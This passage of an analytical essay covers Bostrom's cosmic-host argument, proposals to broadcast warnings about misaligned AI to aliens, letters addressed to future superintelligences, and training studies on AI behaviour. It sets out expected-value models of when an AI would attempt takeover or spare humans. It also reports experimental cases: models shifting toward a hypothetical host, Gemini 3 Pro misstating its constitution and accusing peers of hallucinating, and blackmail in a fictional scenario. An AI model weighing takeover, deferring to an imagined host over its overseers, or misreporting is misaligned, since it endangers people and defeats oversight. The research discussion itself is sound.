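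The 90% constitution raised Gemini 3 Pro's figure to 35%, while the 10% constitution lowered it by 15 percentage points. Claude models responded less, and in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the host 10 points more often. Opus 4.5 chose human welfare 18 points less often, but it mostly chose reducing suffering instead, and chose the host only 4 points more often. Opus 4.6 chose the host 3 points more often, and GPT-5.1 chose it less often.

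Another constitution left out the host, aliens and simulations, and kept only abstract principles, such as choosing policies that similar agents could all adopt. With this constitution, some models chose the host even more often. The table gives the percentage-point change compared with having no constitution.

| Model | 90% constitution | Abstract principles only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +17 | +25 |
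| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +12 | +26 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | +7 | +20 |

This suggests Gemini was responding to the reasoning and not merely to talk of aliens. In separate questions based on Newcomb's problem, the 90% constitution also moved Gemini 3 Pro 29 points towards evidential decision theory, compared with 12 points for Opus 4.5 and 6 for GPT-5.1. OLMo moved the other way, so its answers to the dilemmas may not reflect the same reasoning. The abstract constitution also dropped a rule that gave priority to preventing severe suffering. That rule had led several models to reject the host in a dilemma about an engine that ran on the suffering of simulated minds.

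Most results come from three runs, or 90 answers per model and constitution, so a change of 3 points is about three answers and could easily be chance. Gemini's changes are large enough to take more seriously, but they show only that some wording in a prompt made a model choose the host's side in fictional stories. The experiment gave the models no way to find out whether a host exists or what it wants, and the assumption at the top of the ladder was that an AI could find this out.

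### Hosts that want opposite things

The hardest objection to Bostrom's argument is that possible hosts may make opposite demands. Bostrom himself notes that delaying superintelligence may save the simulators computing power if a simulation runs until a fixed date, but may use more if it runs until its inhabitants build superintelligence. We cannot tell these simulators apart, so their wishes about timing give us no guidance. Greene worries that simulators might end a world that was about to run its own simulations, and such simulators might not want us to build superintelligence at all.

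Signalling has the same problem, since friendly hosts might welcome an announcement that predators would exploit. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* reports a conversation about Bostrom's paper between two copies of Gemini 3 Pro, in which one copy objected that following it would mean betting humanity's future on the universe being "a polite society".

The demands of two opposed hosts cancel only if the hosts are equally likely to exist, equally powerful and equally interested in us, as with the rival gods in the reply to Pascal's wager. Bostrom's earlier draft describes a case of this kind, in which two communities each hold that everybody should favour them exclusively. He says that the two would do well to work out shared norms if they had to deal with each other often. Civilisations that never meet have less reason to compromise.

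We can ignore hosts that do not care what we do, however many there are. We know too little to compare most of the others, although a simulator at least has the advantage of being able to act in our world.

A more promising exception arises when hosts have different goals but not opposite ones. Suppose that two of them want our region's resources for different purposes, and that a share s of the resources is worth √s to each. If everything goes to one host, the total value is 1. If each gets half, the total is

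√0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41

A superintelligence that divided the resources between the two hosts, or left room for both uses, would satisfy their combined values better than one that favoured one host, because each host gains less from additional resources the more it already has. If both hosts valued every extra unit equally, the total value would be 1 however the superintelligence divided the resources. And if one host wanted a thing to exist and the other wanted it not to, no division would satisfy both.

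Members of the host that are in conflict may also agree on a second-best outcome. Bostrom imagines two countries at war that both wish a strong enough arbiter would force them to stop. A good cosmic citizen might try to reduce conflict within the host, as outside countries sometimes do in wars by providing aid, upholding the laws of war or proposing a settlement. He warns that clumsy meddling can make matters worse or draw the mediator into the fight. Nobody could mediate between civilisations that can never communicate, but nearly all of them might prefer that a superintelligence avoid adding another quarrelsome agent to the universe, and it could still do that.

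Opposite demands therefore cancel out most of the specific advice, including whether to hurry and whether to transmit, and leave only a general preference for agents that cooperate and do not try to take everything.

### Whether humility is a usable guide

Bostrom thinks we can guess some of the norms, such as avoiding harm to things the host probably cares about, cooperating where everyone can gain, contributing resources to the common good and not insisting too much on having our own way. He thinks the norms might even have a short version that anyone could understand, such as "Loving kindness". He suggests rescuing a bumblebee that strays into the house as a small way of cooperating with "the great unknown". If cosmic cooperation has even a small chance of working, he thinks it is worth some investment, though he leaves open how the approach would deal with Pascal's mugging.

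ukc10014 regards humility as sensible but weak in practice, because nobody can follow norms without knowing what they are. The essay offers its own list of norms that very different minds might share: keep accurate beliefs, give some weight to every being that matters morally, put the prevention of extreme suffering first, cooperate with similar agents and avoid irreversible mistakes. These are reasonable principles, but they closely resemble the views of some present-day human philosophers, which should make us suspicious of the claim that aliens would arrive at them too.

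Humility is most useful as a reason to keep our options open. We could avoid fixing one set of values forever, and leave some resources uncommitted until we or our successors know more. We would lose little by doing this if there is no host. Bostrom points out that this approach works only if those successors would be willing to follow the norms once they learned them, so what we decide now might still matter to the host.

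Humility is much less useful when the host's supposed wishes conflict with human welfare, because it does not tell us how many people's interests to give up for a norm that may not exist. ukc10014 suggests a kind of parliament of moral views in which cosmic norms begin with a small share of the votes and gain more as we become more confident about them. But somebody still has to decide how the host's representative would vote.

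An AI that deferred to the host could also be deceived. Anyone able to pose as the host, or as its interpreter, could try to make the AI obey them, which Gemini called the "False God Exploit" in one of the conversations. The AI could also make honest mistakes. During a panel discussion with two other models, Gemini 3 Pro insisted that its constitution expressed about 90% confidence in the host, when the actual figure was roughly 10%. The others corrected it with quotations, and in one run it accused them of hallucinating. Later attempts did not reproduce the error. An AI that demanded independent evidence before giving the host more weight would be harder to mislead, but that evidence might never come if the host never makes itself known.

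## Messages meant to influence a superintelligence built on Earth

Bostrom asks how humans could build a superintelligence that a cosmic host would welcome. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* starts from the possibility that we might build a hostile one by mistake. The economist James Miller and Alexey Turchin posted it in November 2025 as James_Miller and avturchin. They want to use the possible existence of aliens to restrain such a machine, or at least to give it a reason to keep us alive.

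Miller and Turchin are concerned about a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with what its makers intended. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, which would turn everything within reach into paperclips. They expect such a machine to spread through space as fast as it could. Radio signals travel faster than any ship, so it might send other civilisations a message containing code or building instructions. Anyone who followed the instructions would create a copy of the machine, which would then take over.

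While humans still control the transmitters, they could send a warning advising other civilisations not to run or build anything from a message sent by Earth until they had "somehow verified" that no malicious AI was in charge here. Miller and Turchin propose sending it with existing equipment, such as the Deep Space Network, when it is not busy.

### Routes by which the warning could help

A warning might lead watchers who are already here to treat us better, although those who follow our media would mainly learn from it that some humans cared about the danger to others. Miller and Turchin think such watchers would probably not let us create a machine that could consume the galaxy, but they do not know whether the watchers would stop us peacefully or destroy us.

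More distant civilisations would be harder to trick once they had heard the warning. The machine would have to reach them by ship, which is slower, so it would gain less from seizing control of Earth.

The warning could also state a rule of reciprocity. Under this rule, recipients would treat an AI more favourably if it had treated its creators well, and humans would do the same for any AI the recipients created. A machine that had taken over Earth would then have a practical reason to keep humans alive and give them decent lives.

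Finally, the text of the warning would become part of the training data for future AI systems. Miller and Turchin hope this might make a superintelligence give more weight to the existence of aliens when deciding what to do with us.

### The AI's choice as a comparison of payoffs

Except for the hope that watchers will treat us better, all these routes work through the machine's own reasoning. Suppose that a takeover would succeed with probability s, that success would be worth V to the machine, and that a failed attempt would be worth nothing. Let N be the value to it of leaving humans in charge. The two options are worth

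takeover: s × V

no takeover: N

The machine should attempt a takeover when its chance of success, s, is greater than N / V. With invented values of 10 for N and 100 for V, s must be above 10%.

After a successful takeover, the machine has to decide whether to spare us. Let c be the value of the resources it would give up by doing so, q the probability that it later meets a civilisation that follows the rule of reciprocity, and G what it would gain from that civilisation's better treatment. Its options are then worth

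sparing us: V − c + q × G

not sparing us: V

Sparing us is better when q × G is greater than c.

| Route | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Watchers treat us better | Nothing in the machine's choice, unless they would also stop a takeover, which lowers s |
| Warned civilisations ignore dangerous signals | Lowers V |
| Civilisations adopt the rule of reciprocity | Raises q |
| The text reaches the machine as training data | The machine's estimates of s, V, q and G, or its goals |

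Even on generous assumptions, the reduction in V has a limited effect. Suppose signals could have captured every region of space at the speed of light, and the machine's ships travel at 90% of that speed. At any later date, a machine restricted to ships would control a sphere with 90% of the radius and 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 73%, of the volume. V would fall from 100 to 73, and the machine would need a chance of success above 13.7% instead of 10%. The warning would deter only a machine whose chance of success lay between those two figures.

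The real effect would be smaller, because a signal can capture only places where somebody receives it and naively follows the instructions. The machine would need ships to reach all the empty planets anyway. If civilisations are as rare as Crawford suspects, the warning barely reduces V.

The rule of reciprocity could make a takeover slightly more attractive. A machine that planned to take over and then spare us would expect V − c + q × G from success, which is more than V whenever sparing us is worthwhile. But a machine that never took over might earn the same reward, which would raise N too.

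The rule also relies on a promise that humans may be unable to keep. They offer to reward alien AIs that behave well, but they could not do so if a hostile machine took over Earth. Other civilisations would have to follow the rule because they liked it, or because they thought humans might have succeeded after all.

### The Andromeda example

Miller and Turchin suggest aiming at distant targets first, including clusters of Sun-like stars in the Andromeda galaxy, which is 2.5 million light-years away. Suppose that a hostile machine takes over soon after we send the warning. Its own signals would arrive just after ours, but the recipients would ignore them, so it would have to send ships. At 90% of the speed of light, the journey takes

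2.5 million ÷ 0.9 ≈ 2.78 million years

The warning takes 2.5 million years to reach its recipients, which gives them about 280,000 years to prepare before the ships arrive. They might build defences strong enough to resist the ships. One comment under the post suggests they might also avenge humanity out of gratitude.

The amount of notice increases with distance and falls sharply as the ships get faster:

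| Distance in light-years | Notice if ships travel at 90% of light speed | Notice at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 years | 1 year |
| 10,000 | 1,100 years | 100 years |
| 2.5 million | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |

A commenter pointed out that 280,000 years is only about long enough for one message to cross Andromeda and a reply to return, which would make it hard for the whole galaxy to organise. The answer was that the warning could arrive at many places at nearly the same time, and each could begin preparing without consulting the others.

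Miller and Turchin have another reason for choosing Andromeda. A machine that wanted to know whether anyone there had heard the warning would have to wait about 5 million years for light to make the round trip. They hope it would treat us well in the meantime. They also argue that civilisations around nearby stars probably know our situation already. Another commenter asked whether that could be true of a civilisation 1,000 light-years away, which our broadcasts have not yet reached. By the same formula, such a civilisation would get about 110 years' notice.

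### When sparing one star system is cheap insurance

The rule of reciprocity seems most promising because sparing us might cost the machine so little. The following figures are invented, apart from the rough number of stars in the galaxy. Suppose that a machine expects to control 100 billion star systems and values them all equally. Leaving the Solar System to humans costs it one system. If it might one day meet a civilisation that would take 1% of its territory in response to the extermination of its makers, it stands to lose a billion systems. Sparing us is then worthwhile if

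q × 1,000,000,000 > 1

so the machine needs to put the chance of such a meeting at only more than one in a billion.

But living humans could endanger the machine. If they had a one-in-a-million chance of building a rival that took 1% of the machine's territory, the expected loss would be 1,000 systems. Sparing us would then mean an expected loss of 1,001 systems in all, and q would have to be above about one in a million. The Solar System might also be worth much more than an average system early on, when it was the machine's only source of material for ships.

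Some civilisations might instead punish a machine for keeping its makers alive, and the two possibilities could largely cancel out, as with Bostrom's opposed hosts. The machine might reasonably refuse to act on any tiny remaining difference, as people resist Pascal's mugging.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a superintelligence would not spare Earth just because doing so would take little energy. If it enclosed the Sun to collect energy, leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would lose it about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the Sun's output. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, but he does not send $77 to everyone who would like it. He would spend the money only on something he wanted. In the insurance argument, the proposed motive for sparing Earth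 is a possible reward, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether the superintelligence believes that somebody might reward it.

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes a different insurer. If humans succeed in building a friendly superintelligence, their descendants could simulate many worlds in which a young, hostile AI takes over. An AI that left the simulated humans free, and changed its own code so that it could never harm them, would receive ten real planets. A hostile AI in the unsimulated world could not tell which kind of world it was in. Let p be its credence that it is in such a simulation. Sparing humans gains it ten planets if it is and costs it one if it is not, so it should spare them when

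10 × p > 1 − p

which is true when p is above one in eleven, or about 9%.

The AI researcher Nate Soares objected that the insurers might be too rare. In his example, our survival depends on 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds. In the many-worlds picture, only about one branch in 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> would then contain survivors, and they would have too few resources to trade for even a single star for everyone else. Matolcsi answers that the odds are not nearly that bad, and that the survivors could also live in branches that separated from ours 200 years ago. Soares also suggested that the survivors might prefer to use their planets for something else. Matolcsi thinks that a few people who remembered the danger could provide enough planets for the scheme, and he promises to be one of them.

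Unlike aliens in Andromeda, these insurers would have an obvious reason to care about humans. But the AI would have to bind itself before it became intelligent enough to work out whether it was in a simulation, and it might see no reason to hurry.

### Objections to the broadcast

Commenters on Miller and Turchin's post asked how large a receiver in Andromeda would have to be, but nobody calculated it. Estimates by Haqq-Misra and colleagues allow a rough calculation. A square kilometre of antennas could detect a tone from the Goldstone radar at 90,000 light-years. Andromeda is about 28 times as far away, and signals weaken with the square of the distance, so the receiver would need about 770 times the area, or 770 square kilometres. That seems manageable for an advanced civilisation, but it would only be enough to detect a bare tone in the radar's beam. Reading a message would take a much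 larger receiver. One reply under the post imagines receivers the size of Dyson spheres, structures built around a whole star.

The recipients would also have to understand the message. Miller and Turchin mention CosmicOS, an artificial language meant to be understandable to anyone who knows physics and computing. A commenter proposed first testing whether human physicists could decipher it without a guide, but nobody in the discussion reported such a test. Someone else replied that they preferred pictures, encoded line by line like an old television signal.

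Even a readable warning might help very few civilisations. A critic argued that only a civilisation about as naive as ours would benefit, and that ours may stay that naive for only a couple of centuries after discovering radio. If this period lasts 200 years and could have fallen at any time in 5 billion years, the chance that our message reaches a given civilisation during it is one in 25 million. More advanced civilisations would presumably already know not to run a stranger's code. The reply was that the potential benefit is enormous and broadcasting is cheap, so even a tiny chance may justify the attempt. A message could also ask older civilisations for help, although help from Andromeda would take at least 5 million years to arrive.

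If we later built a friendly superintelligence, civilisations that had received the warning might distrust everything it sent them. Miller and Turchin accept this risk but point out that silence is also risky, since others might see it as selfish concealment. They also worry that campaigning for the broadcast would seem strange to most people and could damage the credibility of the wider effort to make AI safe.

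The warning might even spread the danger. One commenter imagined a civilisation that had never considered building an artificial mind, learned from us that it was possible, and overtook us. This is hard to rule out, but a civilisation able to decode a digital message has probably thought about computers already. Distance also gives us some protection. Even from Sirius, less than nine light-years away, a ship travelling at 90% of light speed could not get here until about 18 years after we sent the warning.

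The hardest case for the proposal is a superintelligence that is sure nobody is watching. It could study the sky with better instruments than ours and might conclude that we are, for practical purposes, alone. The value of q would then be practically zero, and the rule would not affect its behaviour. Miller and Turchin answer that certainty would be difficult to reach. They imagine a "reverse dark forest", in which civilisations stay mostly silent so that no hostile AI can be sure it is alone. This possibility might influence a young machine that had to act quickly, but an older one could revise its decision at any time unless it had bound itself as Matolcsi proposes.

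Another commenter suggested that fear of aliens could also have the opposite effect, because a machine that expected rivals to prepare for its arrival might expand faster. One reply argued that exposing a future AI as possibly misaligned would make it try harder to appear aligned. That would be good for us if it had to keep behaving well to convince anyone, but it could also make a hostile machine harder to detect.

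A powerful beam, like any other METI broadcast, could reveal Earth to dangerous civilisations. Miller and Turchin consider this fear misplaced, because by the time anyone could respond we would almost certainly have a superintelligence to defend or represent us. According to one reply, the choice depends on whether dangerous AI is impossible and slow-moving aliens are nearby, or dangerous AI is coming soon and the aliens are far away. This leaves out the possibility that AI is dangerous and aliens are nearby. Someone could also send the warning from a private transmitter without waiting for agreement, according to the same discussion, which is the situation the unilateralist's curse describes.

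### A bargain with civilisations that do not yet exist

*Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens* proposes a stricter deal (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Humanity would send out everything it knows about making AI safe, with as little other knowledge of AI as possible. It would also commit any friendly superintelligence it built to follow three rules when it met another one:

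- If the other superintelligence did not share its makers' values, ours would act against it.
- If the other one did share them, but its makers had heard about our commitment and not made the same one, ours would still act against it.
- If its makers had made the same commitment, and ours could verify this from the other's code, the two would cooperate and share the universe.

Acting against another superintelligence could mean going to war with it or filling space with whatever it most disliked. The second rule exists because a civilisation that declined to join would otherwise be protected by the agreement without contributing to it.

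Humans would benefit even if they failed. A hostile superintelligence on Earth would have to consider that it might meet members of the agreement later, and it might change its own goals to be kinder to us in order to avoid a war. The essay assumes that each superintelligence expands at a steady speed in all directions, so that its resources grow with the cube of its age. It also assumes that the chance of winning a war is proportional to resources. If ours has existed for time t when the two meet, and theirs for time u, the odds in favour of ours are

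t<sup>3</sup> to u<sup>3</sup>

If ours is twice as old, the odds are 8 to 1 in its favour, so it has a one in nine chance of losing. If it is ten times as old, the chance falls to about one in 1,000. Even then, with 100 billion star systems at stake, its expected loss would be about 100 million systems, far more than the one system that humans need.

Most of these other civilisations need not exist yet, because expansion might take billions of years to bring the two sides together. A warning is useful only for a short period in any one civilisation's history, but later civilisations could also receive the message if it lasted. By its own account, though, the essay offers no good way to send one. It gives a few hundred light-years as the range over which our radio signals stay legible, and its alternatives include using a particle accelerator as an antenna and sending out bacteria with the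 message in their DNA. Humans might need a friendly superintelligence before they could send the message at all, according to the essay.

Its fallback is for humanity to make the commitment without sending anything, on the grounds that this would be evidence that others will do the same. The plan then becomes a form of acausal cooperation, which is open to doubt because distant minds may not resemble ours.

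The harsher terms strengthen the incentive but create new problems. Miller and Turchin's rule promises better treatment, whereas this plan threatens war and would punish peaceful civilisations for not joining. A superintelligence with a firm policy of ignoring threats would not change its goals, and the members of the agreement would then have to fight it or abandon their commitment. The essay suggests that organisations developing AI on Earth could make a similar agreement. Unlike the civilisations, they could easily exchange messages.

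### Letters to future AIs

Text can reach an AI built on Earth through its training data, so no radio transmission is needed. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2017) addressed the machines directly and said that the text needed no implementation beyond making sure that a future AI read it early on. Miller, Häggström and colleagues (2023) wrote a longer letter, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*. It begins "Dear Computer Superintelligence" and assumes that the reader neither loves nor hates humans but could use their atoms for something else.

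The appeal gives reasons that such a reader might accept. Humans could be useful later, and reviving them after extinction would probably take a lot of resources. Other AIs might be unwilling to trade with a machine that had seized its makers' property. An apparent chance to exterminate humans might be a trap or a test in a simulation. The machine might also be mistaken about its own goals, so it should at least wait until it understood them.

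The section on aliens argues, much as the later broadcast proposal does, that treating humans well might show other civilisations that the machine could be trusted. According to the letter, any aliens now watching Earth do not object to biological life, since we have survived, but they might object to its replacement by paperclips. A machine might try to cheat by exterminating us and creating new humans to show to visitors, but aliens who had received our old broadcasts could notice the difference.

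*Epistle to the Successors*, a later forum post, reworks the appeal and says openly that the arguments could enter training data and influence an AI's values. Chakrabarti (2025) revised the text again to make it less centred on humans. The new version asks the AI to protect the conditions for life on Earth as well as our species, and argues that human ways of thinking might usefully complement its own. It also suggests that an AI that spared its creators would help establish a norm that might one day protect it from AIs it had created. Chakrabarti calls the effort "likely" quixotic.

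Several readers of the appeal agreed that it was unlikely to work. One wrote that a superintelligence would already know every argument in it. Another, answering as an AI with a worthless goal, said it would keep humans only until it knew whether they were useful. Others thought the passages about traps and simulations might read as threats. A more serious worry was that the letter gives a machine reasons to keep humans alive but no reasons to make their lives worth living. Matolcsi's offer is more specific on this point, since the AI would receive only two planets for preserving people as simulations and ten for leaving them physically alive and free.

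Miller nevertheless thinks that a superintelligence's self-interest is our best hope. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* puts our chance of survival between 10% and 40%, depending mostly on whether even a misaligned superintelligence might see some practical benefit in preserving us.

A letter and a broadcast would influence an AI in different ways. An AI that knew the broadcast had been proposed but never sent would have no reason to think anyone in Andromeda was prepared for its arrival. It might still accept the letter's arguments, but only if text in its training data could change what it believed or wanted.

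### Whether such texts change how AI models behave

Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these letters, or a warning to aliens, changes a model's behaviour, but researchers have tested other texts about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. They added artificial documents about AIs facing important decisions to the other two models' data, making up about 1% of the total. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

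They then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the bad one. The documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| Training data | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
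| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Both models were then trained further to act as assistants and given an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. On the first set, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs still chose badly less often, 9% of the time compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Training text about AIs can therefore affect how a model behaves, at least in small models and simple tests.

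A single letter would be a tiny part of such training data. Tice and colleagues added as much text as nearly 800,000 letters of 7,000 tokens each (tokens are the word fragments that models process). About a tenth of that amount, inserted near the end of training, worked almost as well.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports less encouraging results from a larger model. The researchers trained one version on 230,000 of the same documents about well-behaved AIs and another on 230,000 about badly behaved ones, then trained both to reason about mathematics and code. The expected difference appeared on the original multiple-choice questions, but mostly disappeared in realistic conversations and in tasks where the model acted as an agent. On some tests, the version trained on documents about badly behaved AIs behaved better. OpenAI suggests that training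 on the subject at all may have mattered more than whether the AIs in the documents behaved well or badly.

Researchers at Anthropic had more success with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used texts about the principles Anthropic wants its Claude models to follow and stories about AIs behaving admirably. Training on these texts cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in a fictional scenario where a model could resort to it. The improvement lasted through later training by trial and error. In separate work, Anthropic combined documents explaining a set of principles with example conversations, which reduced one model's rate of misbehaviour from 68% to 5%, far more than either achieved alone.

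Stories may not be the most efficient form for these messages. *Special Persona Training* describes a project in which a team generated 40,000 stories about angelic beings who always help humanity. Researchers trained a model on the stories and told it that it was one of those beings. The results were mildly positive, but dense, repetitive statements that the beings were always good seemed to work better.

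One result from Kutasov and colleagues is somewhat encouraging for the letter-writers, whose letters consist almost entirely of reasons. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave reduced the model's own misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, but when the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Most of the reasons in the letters, however, appeal to self-interest rather than ethics. An AI that spared humans only because somebody might be watching could stop sparing them if it decided that nobody was watching.

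All these experiments also depended on developers who chose the texts and supplied them in bulk. The developers of a future AI could at least decide what it reads. One reader of the 2023 appeal asked why anyone would plead with an AI that did not exist yet instead of with the people trying to build it.
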